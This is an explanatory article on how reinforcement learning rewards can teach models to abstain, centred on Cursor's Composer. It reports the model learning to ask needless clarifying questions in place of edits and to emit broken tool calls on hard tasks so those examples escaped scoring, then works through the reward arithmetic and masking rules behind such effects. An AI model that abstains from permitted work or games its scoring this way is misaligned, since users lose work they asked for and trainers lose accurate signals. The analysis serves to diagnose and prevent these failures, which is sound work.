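# Degenerate abstention: when penalising bad output teaches a model to avoid producing any

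## How a coding model learned to ask questions instead of editing

In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. This can go wrong when only the work a model has done is scored. An abstention is a response that does not attempt the task, such as a refusal, an "I don't know", silence, or a question in place of an edit, so it contains no work to mark down. If attempts often lose points and abstentions never do, training favours abstaining, even on tasks where an attempt would serve the user better. Abstention that persists for this reason is called degenerate abstention.

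The clearest public case is Composer, a coding model developed by Cursor, the company behind the AI code editor. Given a request in plain language, Composer works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes the user's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the model at one point began answering risky requests with clarifying questions. The share of requests on which it edited code fell steeply. Cursor detected the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

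### How live use becomes training

Coding models do most of their reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers copy a programmer's working environment, set the model a task in it and score the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer is easier to simulate than the person who oversees and directs Cursor's model, Composer. Any simulated user introduces errors. Cursor therefore added a stage of training on sessions with real users, which it calls real-time RL.

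Each training cycle starts with Cursor serving users a checkpoint, or saved version, of its Composer model. Software in the editor records how users respond, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals. The training system uses these signals to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor then checks the adjusted model for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its in-house benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting data again. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day.

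The model being trained is called the policy, as in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. More exactly, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Given a terse bug report, for example, Composer's policy might put 90% on making an edit and 10% on asking a question first. The reward is the number that an action earns. A policy gradient method uses rewards to adjust these probabilities, and Cursor had already used one on Tab, its autocomplete model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the policy acts with some randomness, the trainers observe which actions led to high or low reward, and the update makes high-reward actions more probable and low-reward actions less probable. The update uses only the reward, not the reason an action earned it.

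The hurry has a mathematical cause, because the estimate behind each update is sound only for actions taken by the policy being trained. Once the weights change, earlier sessions come from a different model. Practitioners call data from the current policy "on-policy". Jackson and colleagues add that even with on-policy data, the live signal is noisy and large batches are needed to see progress. With stale data, they would expect a greater chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

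Training usually weighs an output by its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, usually an average. An output that earns zero reward can therefore have a positive advantage if the alternatives earn negative rewards. In simulation, the average is easy to get because the model can try one task many times. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for Composer's training, gives 16 or 128 tries as examples. GRPO, a common training method, scores each try against the average of its group. A live user makes a request once and gets one response, so there is no group to average over. Cursor has not published what baseline it uses instead.

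### Why a question could beat an edit

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a turn in which it only asked a question had no edit to score. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write".

As an invented example, suppose users keep 30% of Composer's edits on a certain class of hard requests and reject the other 70%. Suppose also that a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit then earns −0.4 on average. If the policy edits nine times in ten and asks one time in ten, its average reward is −0.36. A question scores 0.36 above that average, so the update makes questions more likely even though they earn nothing. These rewards don't account for the many users who would happily accept a 30% chance of finished work when a bad edit takes only a moment to undo.

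Giving a model zero reward for doing nothing can be appropriate, as it was for Tab, Cursor's model that predicts a programmer's next change and can display it as a suggestion. Tab should often show nothing, because even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their approach with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so Tab does better to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The actual reward was more complicated and also took account of the suggestion's size. Cursor wanted fewer suggestions, and the version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

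Unlike the Tab reward, Composer's apparently had no turning point. Jackson and colleagues write that because of "a particular quirk" in the reward function "the incentive never reverses", and that editing rates, left alone, "decrease precipitously". They do not say what the quirk was, but it was probably more than a score of zero for asking a question. If good edits had earned a fair number of points, editing would have scored higher than asking on easy requests, where most edits succeed. The editing rate should then have levelled off once the model was asking questions on the hard requests and editing on the easy ones. The rate could keep falling if edits could lose points but seldom gain any, because asking would then score higher on every kind of request. This is a guess based on the reported fall in editing, and other reward designs could have had the same effect.

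### Why it was hard to see

Cursor treats the episode as a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers of the score wanted. The same account gives two other examples. One is code chopped into artificially small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity. The other is the broken tool calls that Composer learned to emit on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken calls before training. A broken tool call is easy to spot in a single transcript. Excessive questioning is harder to detect, because asking about the scope of a change is often good practice, and only a review of many conversations would show that Composer was asking too often.

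Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit, but it holds only if, as they say themselves, the reward captures what users want. A user's irritation at needless questions corrects the model only if it lowers the reward by more than the penalty the model avoids by asking. In this case, it evidently did not. Monitoring caught the problem, and the chart that accompanies the account tracks the percentage of Composer's responses that edit code.

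It is also a little puzzling that the tests before each release did not stop the decline, or at least are not credited with stopping it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as a set of real engineering tasks with a median of 181 changed lines, so a model that responded with questions instead of edits should score badly. The published material does not establish why the tests missed the problem, if they did. The decline from one checkpoint to the next may have been too small to count as a significant regression, or the habit may have appeared mainly with live users, who can answer questions.

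### Justified questions and degenerate ones

Jackson and colleagues say that in general they want Cursor's Composer model to clarify ambiguous prompts and avoid over-eager editing. If a user writes "make the login faster" in a project with two separate login systems, a question is more helpful than a rewrite of the wrong one. But a user who asks for a typo in a heading to be fixed is better served by the fix than by a question about the page's preferred tone. The model responds with a question in both cases. An abstention is degenerate when an attempt would have served the user better and the habit persists because it avoids a bad score.

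A question is useful when the user knows something that the model needs and lacks. Composer's reward favoured asking whenever the edit was likely to go badly. These conditions overlap, since vague requests lead to bad edits. But when a request is clear and technically difficult, the risk of failure is high even though the user has nothing to add, so a question only delays the work. Cursor's description of the deferred edits as "risky" fits a model that had learned to respond to difficulty at least as much as to ambiguity, though the company has published no breakdown of the questions Composer asked.

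Necessary questions are hard to tell from unnecessary ones in coding because programmers write short requests. The median task description in CursorBench is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares it with. There is nearly always something a model could reasonably ask about a request that short, so an instruction to ask only when the prompt is ambiguous still permits many questions.

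A turn without an edit is not always an abstention. The same report lists answering questions, writing plans, sorting out version-control problems and monitoring long-running jobs among the common uses of the agent. If a user asks how a function works and the agent explains it, the agent has fully attempted the task. The edit rate, the share of all requests on which a coding agent edits, is therefore a usable but rough measure of how often it attempts its tasks.

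### What Cursor has and has not disclosed

Cursor's account covers the clarifying-question episode in one paragraph and a chart. Cursor has not published the reward formula or the nature of the quirk, and the text includes no figure for the size or duration of the fall in the edit rate. Jackson and colleagues write only that they modified the reward function to "stabilize" the behaviour, so it is unclear whether editing returned to its earlier level or merely stopped falling. The basic story is believable, partly because it is mildly embarrassing for Cursor and partly because the incentive would be expected to have this effect. But it is a company's description of its own product, and no outside researcher has published a check of it against the training data.

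Cursor's researchers write of Composer "recognizing" that it would escape punishment, and of its having "figured out" the trick with broken tool calls. These phrases should be read as shorthand for what training selected. Policy gradient updates raise the probability of responses that score above the baseline, and they would have done so here whether or not anything inside the model corresponded to a thought about penalties. The model may well have some internal estimate of its chance of success. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that Tab does, since it has to behave differently on either side of the 25% line. But such an estimate does not imply an intention to avoid blame, and the published evidence does not address intentions.

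Cursor has since said more about how it trains its models, but little of it concerns this case. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, also from March 2026, describes how Cursor's researchers watch for emergent behaviours during training and sometimes add a reward to counter one. Its examples are a model that left long chains of reasoning in code comments and a model that resorted to using only the terminal. The report also describes two tests relevant to the balance between asking and editing. One examines how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and the other asks questions it should answer without changing the code. A model that never edited anything would do well on the second test, so that test can only catch unwanted edits. The results section has no scores for either test, and the main text does not mention the clarifying questions.

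In a May 2026 interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, confirmed that the company was still using real-time RL. He said it looked for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output and produced a new version every few hours. The host also asked about the reward signal in Composer's training, but did not get an answer she could broadcast.

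Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the same month, describes a method for correcting single missteps within a long session. The trainers insert a short hint where the model went wrong, then train the model without the hint towards the probabilities it produced with the hint. Cursor applied this to coding style and communication, among other behaviours. The method could in principle target needless questions directly, but Cursor does not report using it for that. The hacks Cursor reports from that training run are of another kind. In one, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a larger model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on problems in constructed environments, and does not mention real-time RL or models asking questions instead of editing.

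## Working out what each action earns

Cursor has not published Composer's reward formula, so the exact fault remains unknown. A designer who does have the formula can look for this kind of fault before any training, using a table of a few numbers. Each row of the table is an action the model can take, each column is a way things can turn out, and each cell holds the reward. For a coding agent the smallest useful payoff table has two rows. Let an accepted edit earn a and a rejected edit lose b:

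| | User would accept the edit | User would reject the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | a | −b |
| No edit | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row has the same number twice because, without an edit, the reward code cannot determine whether the user would have liked one. The numbers should come from the code that computes the reward, which can differ from what its designers intended. For example, a designer who wants to reward good editing might average a quality score over the lines changed. A response that changes no lines then earns whatever the code returns for an empty list, which is often a zero that nobody chose.

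### The answering threshold

Let p be the chance that the user would accept the edit. Editing earns a with probability p and loses b with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns pa − (1 − p)b. Doing nothing earns 0. Editing therefore earns more when pa is greater than (1 − p)b. Collecting the terms in p gives p(a + b) > b, or

p > b/(a + b).

The answering threshold is the chance of success above which an attempt earns more on average than abstaining. If an accepted edit earns 2, a rejected one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0, the threshold is one third.

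The choice between attempting and abstaining depends only on the ratio of b to a. Dividing every cell by a gives a table in which a right attempt earns 1, a wrong one loses the error penalty λ = b/a, and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Adding the same number to every cell doesn't change the choice either. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) adds λ, so that abstaining earns λ for certain, while an attempt earns 1 + λ if right and 0 if wrong. This makes it easier to see that abstaining is the safe option and attempting is the gamble.

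Designers can also write the same incentive as partial credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an error penalty of λ is equivalent to giving λ/(1 + λ) credit for abstaining when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. A penalty of 3 amounts to 75% credit for "I don't know". A team that never penalises errors may therefore still have created a strong incentive to abstain through partial credit. The equivalence holds only if the added constant goes into every cell, including the cells for doing nothing. A bonus of 0.2 for edits alone does change the choice, because it lowers the threshold to (b − 0.2)/(a + b).

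The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the optimal rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual modern statement of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1, a correct classification has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c. The system should then classify only if the most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. An error penalty of 4 gives the same threshold.

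According to the same paper, a system following the rule doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because it would classify in either case. A language model can likewise follow the rule with a poor general sense of probability, provided it can tell which side of the threshold a request falls on.

### From free guesses to pure penalty

The table below gives the threshold for five rewards, and what an attempt earns on average when it has a 70% chance of success.

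| Right, wrong, abstain | Answering threshold | Average for an attempt at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 1, −3, 0 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 1, −9, 0 | 90% | −2.0 |
| 0, −1, 0 | 100% | −0.3 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, which is more than the zero earned by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing always beats abstaining under such marking, so this reward leads a model to bluff.

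The middle rows add an error penalty, as some human exams do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same argument, cites the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams and older forms of the American SAT as examples. It proposes telling the model the threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (It gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 raises the threshold only from 75% to 90%, and a threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99.

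Rearranged, the formula shows that an attempt at a task with success chance p is worth making as long as the penalty is below p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov use this with a small language model that got 70.1% of its answers to grade-school maths problems right before reinforcement learning, which gives a break-even penalty of about 2.3. This calculation assumes the problems are equally hard, which they are not, so the figure is a guide to the whole set but is of little use for any one problem.

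With the bottom row, (0, −1, 0), an attempt can lose a point but can't gain one. It earns −(1 − p) on average, which is negative for any p below 1. Even with a 99% chance of success, the model does better by abstaining, and at 100% the two choices earn the same. The formula gives the same threshold, b/b = 1, when a = 0.

The size of the penalty makes no difference here. Rewards of (0, −0.01, 0) and (0, −100, 0) have the same threshold, so a team that softens the penalty because its model has started abstaining does not remove the incentive to abstain. To do that, it would have to reward success or penalise abstention.

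Nobody is likely to write a pure penalty on purpose, but it is easy to build one by accident. Suppose a reward subtracts points for failing tests, style warnings, reverted lines and annoyed replies. Each check is sensible, but a flawless edit triggers none of them and scores zero, the same as an empty response. Adding a small reward for success does not help much. If an accepted edit earns 0.05 and a rejected one loses 1, an edit still needs more than a 95% chance of acceptance to score better on average than an empty response.

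### Cursor Tab's numbers

For Cursor's simplified Tab reward of September 2025, (0.75, −0.25, 0), the formula gives the 25% threshold and an error penalty of one third on the standard scale. In general, a reward of 1 − t for success, −t for failure and 0 for abstention sets the threshold at t. A suggestion that the user accepts with probability p then earns p − t on average. For Tab, a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance earns an average of −0.15, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.35.

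Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the result as a policy that "targets a particular accept rate". Strictly, the reward sets a minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate should be higher than that minimum. If the chances of acceptance were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Tab would show every suggestion above 25%, and users would accept 62.5% of what they saw.

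Cursor's researchers compare this with GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot scored each possible suggestion with a separate small model, using 11 features such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's researchers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, in which case Copilot was applying Chow's rule outside the main model. Rewards of 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one would train the main model itself to apply the same threshold.

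### What doing nothing costs the user

A reward of zero for showing nothing is about right for Tab. It runs unprompted whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If it shows nothing, the programmer keeps typing and loses no time, while a wrong suggestion is a distraction. Staying silent when a good suggestion was available is a missed opportunity, but the table already includes that loss, because Tab forgoes the 0.75.

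An agent with a task is in a different position. Its user has spent time writing the request and waiting for the response. If nothing comes back, that time has gone and the task is still there. Call this loss d, and measure every outcome against the position the user would have been in without making the request:

| | User would accept the edit | User would reject the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | a | −b |
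| No edit | −d | −d |

Editing now pays when pa − (1 − p)b is greater than −d, which gives

p > (b − d)/(a + b).

With a = b = 1 and d = 0, the threshold is 50%. Raising d to 0.5 halves it to 25%. Even a small d helps somewhat under the pure penalty (0, −1, 0), where subtracting 0.1 for no edit lowers the threshold from 100% to 90%.

The top of the fraction, b − d, is how much more harm a rejected edit does than no edit. A user who rejects an edit has still waited and still has the task to do, so b includes d, plus the trouble of reading the edit and undoing it. A designer who sets b by how much rejected edits annoy users, but leaves d at zero, penalises the edit for time the user would have lost anyway. This is probably the most common reason a well-meant reward sets the threshold too high, though no one seems to have measured how often it happens.

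The extra harm varies widely between requests. With a at 1 and d at 0.5, the threshold is about 3% if the extra harm is 0.05, the trouble of undoing a bad edit to a heading. It is about 87% if the extra harm is 10, because the edit might delete customer records. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that allows for this variation, with a rejection cost c(x) that depends on the case x. The system rejects only when its best class has a probability of at most 1 − c(x), so a higher rejection cost lowers the probability needed to attempt a case.

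Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, addressed much the same problem in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. His table gives values for acting and not acting, both when the user wants the service and when they don't. Acting and not acting have the same average value when the probability that the user wants the service equals a threshold he calls p*. If H is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and B is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, then p* = H / (H + B).

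Horvitz also says that p* should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm, and rise when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm. His uncertainty was about what the user wanted. Someone who gives a coding agent a task has usually said what they want, so more of the doubt is about whether the edit will work, but the arithmetic is the same. Horvitz also gave asking the user its own row of payoffs, which Composer's reward evidently lacked.

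The value of d should stay below b. Once it reaches b, the threshold is zero and the model does best by attempting everything, including edits that are nearly certain to fail. The model would then replace needless questions with the over-eager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid. A flat penalty on every response without an edit would also penalise necessary questions and answers to requests that only call for an explanation.

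It is also hard to say what d is. Kalai and colleagues note that the value of a response depends on context, and they would rather state the scoring in the prompt than guess at it. That works for an exam, but a programmer asking for a bug fix isn't going to supply a penalty. Still, there is good reason to think the threshold should often be lower for coding than for factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, says in introducing its AA-Omniscience benchmark that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful when coding new features. The benchmark's index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and doesn't penalise refusals, so its threshold is 50%. That may suit trivia, but it looks too high for an edit that the user can test in a minute and discard with one click.

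### An illustrative reconstruction of Composer's incentive

The numbers in this reconstruction are invented. Suppose 40% of requests are easy, and an edit on these has a 95% chance of being accepted. Another 30% are moderately hard, with a 60% chance, and the remaining 30% are hard, with a 30% chance. An edit's average chance of acceptance across all requests is 65%. On each request, the model either edits or asks a question.

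| Accepted edit, rejected edit, question | Threshold | Requests where editing pays | Average reward for always editing | Average reward for the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1, −3, 0 | 75% | 40% | −0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0, −1, 0 | 100% | 0% | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1, −1, −0.5 | 25% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Three of these rewards give exactly zero for asking a question, and the best edit rates under them are 70%, 40% and 0%. A zero for asking therefore doesn't by itself make it best to always ask, because asking is better only when the chance of success is below the threshold. The effect on the edit rate depends on how many requests fall below it.

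*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that answering everything loses points on average exactly when the mean chance of success is below the threshold. In one of the paper's simulated settings the mean is 0.55, which is above the 50% threshold for an error penalty of 1 but well below the 82% threshold for a penalty of 4.5. In the (1, −3, 0) row above, the threshold is 75% and the mean is 65%, so always editing earns −0.40, less than always asking. Editing the easy requests and asking about the rest earns 0.32, but a policy has to tell the requests apart to do this, and the payoff table cannot show whether training will produce such a policy.

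Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in the prompt. Under scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four did worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's incentive as one that never reversed. That does not fit (1, −1, 0) or (1, −3, 0), under which editing should have settled at 70% or 40% respectively. Of the rewards in the table, only the pure penalty and the one that gives 1 for a question favour asking on every request.

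Only part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so asking a question might have earned points from the rest. In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, Cursor counted how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. If the reward included a similar measure, a user who answered a needless question could have been counted as satisfied. Cursor has not said that the reward included one, and the pure penalty is the simpler explanation.

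The mix of requests also limits what a designer can learn from a reward that worked elsewhere. Under (1, −3, 0), the best edit rate would be 80% on test tasks with 80% easy requests, but only 10% among users who sent 10% easy requests. To fill in the last columns of the table for a real product, a designer needs the distribution of success chances on real requests, including those where the current model tends to ask.

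## Finding outputs that escape scoring

A payoff table assumes that every output gets a reward, but training software often discards some outputs before scoring them, for example because it could not parse them or they exceeded a length limit. These outputs have no row in the table, and a designer who reads only the reward code will miss them.

An output that earns zero still counts towards the average reward, so if other attempts at the task average more than zero, the update makes that output less likely. An unscored output has no advantage value, so it adds nothing to the update. It can still become more common, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. When an update lowers the total probability of the scored attempts, it raises that of the unscored outputs by the same amount.

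### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's Composer model acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that make the surrounding software read a file or run a command. A call with a missing bracket, for example, is invalid, and the software cannot carry it out. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. That probably seemed reasonable, since a broken message looks more like corrupt data than a decision about the task.

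Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A proper attempt at such a task would often have received a negative reward, whereas a broken call removed the whole example from the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't report how common the calls became or how quickly they stopped.

Broken calls became more common, particularly on the hard tasks, even though none ever earned a reward. A small model of the update accounts for both the increase and why it occurred mainly on hard tasks.

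### Where the push comes from

Suppose the policy first chooses between attempting the task and, with probability u, taking an unscored exit such as a broken call. An attempt earns an average reward of r on this prompt, and the trainers subtract a baseline V. We track the log-odds of the exit, log(u/(1 − u)), which rise with u.

A policy gradient update multiplies the advantage of each sampled action by the rate at which that action's log-probability changes with the log-odds. For an attempt, this rate is −u. Attempts occur with probability 1 − u and have an average advantage of r − V. Exits contribute nothing, because they have no advantage. The expected push on the exit's log-odds is therefore

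−u(1 − u)(r − V).

This is positive whenever r is below V, so the exit becomes more likely on prompts where attempts do worse than the baseline, even though no exit has ever received any reward.

If the trainers had given the exit a reward of e instead, exits would have added u(1 − u)(e − V) to the push, for a total of u(1 − u)(e − r). The baseline cancels, leaving only the comparison between exiting and attempting. Setting e equal to V gives the same push as leaving the exit unscored, so discarding an output has the same average effect on this choice as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. If the average reward is 0.3, trainers who discard broken calls are in effect giving each one a reward of 0.3.

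The invented mix of easy, moderate and hard requests from the payoff calculation shows the effect. An accepted edit scores 1 and a rejected one scores −1. Attempts earn an average of 0.9 on easy requests, 0.2 on moderate ones and −0.4 on hard ones, and a baseline shared across all requests is 0.3. The table gives the push on the exit when the policy exits 10% of the time on every kind of request.

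| Requests | Exit discarded | Exit earns 0 | Exit earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.054 | −0.081 | −0.171 |
| Moderate | +0.009 | −0.018 | −0.108 |
| Hard | +0.063 | +0.036 | −0.054 |

Discarding outputs that escape scoring makes the model produce them more often on hard requests and less often on easy ones, which is the pattern Cursor saw. Scoring them at −1, the same as a rejected edit, makes the model produce them less often on all requests. Cursor has not published the score it used for its negative examples.

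Recomputing the baseline from scored outputs only creates a further problem. As the policy abandons the hard requests, their low rewards drop out of the average, and the baseline rises from 0.3 to 0.6 once they have all gone. Attempts at moderate requests then fall short of the baseline by 0.4 instead of 0.1, so the policy abandons those too, and the baseline rises to 0.9. A policy that can tell the three kinds apart ends up attempting only the easy 40% of requests, whereas it would still have attempted 70% if exiting scored zero. Real requests don't fall into three distinct kinds, so the decline could go further. Leaving clarifying questions unscored would have the same effect, which is another possible explanation for why the incentive never reversed in Composer's case. Cursor has not said whether it dropped those turns or scored them at zero.

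### Baselines for a single prompt

GRPO gives each prompt its own baseline, so outputs for hard prompts are no longer at a disadvantage against outputs for easy ones. What the model learns then depends on whether the group's average includes the outputs that escape scoring.

If the trainers leave exits out of the average, V equals r and the push is zero. This holds exactly in each group, because the advantages of the scored attempts add up to zero. If they count exits in the average at a reward of e but leave them out of the update, V is (1 − u)r + ue and the push becomes −u²(1 − u)(r − e), which is u times the push under full scoring.

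Take a prompt on which 40% of outputs are exits, attempts earn 0.5 and an exit counts as 0. Full scoring pushes the exit's log-odds down by 0.12. Counting exits only in the baseline pushes them down by 0.048, and leaving them out altogether gives no push. The difference is larger for rare exits. When 1% of outputs are exits, counting them only in the baseline leaves a hundredth of the usual pressure against them. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

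Training on live requests, which has no such groups, is more exposed to the shared-baseline problem than training in simulation.

### A test on answers cut off at a length limit

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these rules directly in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, though on over-long answers rather than broken calls. To save computation, they began training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. At the start of this training, about 40% of answers hit the limit. A cut-off answer has no final result to check, so it scored 0, the same as a wrong one.

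Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because the model learned to finish within the limit, while the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply. He and colleagues suspected that giving cut-off answers zero reward added noise, since some would have been right with more room. They tried masking, or giving an output no weight in the update, and compared three rules with 16 answers per prompt.

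| Rule for cut-off answers | Predicted push on cut-offs | Observed share of cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 in the baseline and the update | Down | Fell |
| Count as 0 in the baseline, mask in the update | Down, more weakly | In between |
| Leave out of both | None | Rose steadily |

The order of the results matches the derivation, but the steady rise doesn't, because the formula predicts no push when cut-off answers are in neither the baseline nor the update. He and colleagues call the rise "a form of reward hacking", but under this rule the model being trained gains nothing from running over the limit, at least in the two-stage model. A better explanation may be that something else was making answers longer and the rule had removed the only pressure against it.

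*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a plausible cause of such a drift. In its experiments, answers grew longer during training even on problems where every sampled answer was right and GRPO therefore gave zero advantage. The paper argues that this happens because training on hard problems makes the model use more reasoning words everywhere, and each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

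*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar case in coding. It retired tasks from training once the model had solved them in all eight tries, and later retested the model on them. Between updates 350 and 500, runs that ended in a format error or a cut-off rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 on one set of retired tasks. Such runs lost a point in training, but training no longer sampled these tasks. A larger model in the same setup showed no such rise. Unscored outputs can therefore spread through drift as well as because the formula pushes the model towards them, and the reward does not stop them in either case.

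When He and colleagues left cut-off answers out of both calculations, the accuracy of finished answers rose while overall accuracy fell. When tested with a limit of 32K tokens, which few answers reach, models trained under all three rules scored the same on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam. Masking had neither damaged nor improved the model's ability, and the unmasked model used far fewer tokens. He and colleagues trained their final models without a mask.

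### A collapse that masking probably did not cause

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, report a failure that at first looks like Composer's. They trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with tool calls written in JSON, a strict format for structured text. After about 40 training steps, the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-4B, often collapsed and produced many malformed calls, which crashed training. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, was reasonably stable.

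Zeng and colleagues do not attribute the collapse to masking. In the version that collapsed, the software returned an error message after a malformed call and let the model continue. The masking rule covers only runs that exceed the limit on tokens or turns. If the mask was already in place, a run that used all eight turns on malformed calls would have hit that limit and been excluded from the update, but they do not report this happening.

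Liu and colleagues describe a more likely mechanism. If the software helps a model past a malformed call and the run then succeeds, the call is rewarded along with the rest of the run, rather than just escaping a penalty as Composer's broken calls did. Zeng and colleagues solved the problem by ending the run at the first malformed call and applying a penalty of 0.2.

Liu and colleagues adopted a similar rule for coding agents. A malformed call or an exhausted budget ends the run with zero reward, and the run stays in the batch. In a test on 160 tasks, training with this rule plateaued at 74.5%, then began to collapse with format problems at the 42nd pass through the tasks. The rule inspected each call only after a parser had tidied it. When Liu and colleagues also checked the raw text, the collapse did not occur, and the reward peaked at 87.3%.

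If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, giving exits a reward of 0 discourages them only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. On a task the model always fails, an attempt also earns 0, so exiting is just as good. The penalty of −1 that Liu and colleagues used in their longer runs makes exiting worse than an ordinary failure.

### The case for masking and the reply

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, defends masking. It argues that penalising a cut-off answer can punish sound reasoning purely for its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. It reports that masking these answers made training considerably more stable. Adding the mask to plain GRPO raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

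Zeng and colleagues also found that masking helped. Between 10% and 15% of their runs hit a limit without producing a valid answer. They counted these runs in the baseline at −0.2 but masked them in the update, which by the formula above leaves 10% to 15% of the pressure of full scoring. When they instead included the runs in the update as negative examples, scores fell on all four test sets they compared, from 0.474 to 0.432 in the worst case.

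The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that a mask is "the absence of pressure". Users get the finished model's over-long answers too, so training on a filtered subset optimises for conditions that won't exist in use. kalomaze cites the documentation for verl, a training library, which reports that the best DAPO run left out the mask because it overlapped with DAPO's separate length penalty.

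That penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A correct answer therefore earns more if it is short, which gives the model a reason to stay below the limit that masking cannot provide. The documentation's remark weakens the case that DAPO's results depended on masking, though it doesn't show that masking was harmful.

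kalomaze also complains that DAPO computes the baseline before it masks, so the long answers affect the average and then vanish. This is the weaker objection. Keeping them in the baseline is what preserves some pressure against them, and in the experiment by He and colleagues it was the rule that removed them from both that let cut-offs rise.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because studies differ in how many of the discarded outputs would have been good. With a tight limit, many cut-off answers are sound but unfinished, so penalising them is noisy. An answer that exceeds a generous limit is more likely to have gone wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) fits this account. Masking helped at a limit of 8K tokens, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K, and at 32K training worked better without it. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, also found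 substantial benefits at 8K, but at 20K models trained with masking tended to write longer answers than those trained without it.

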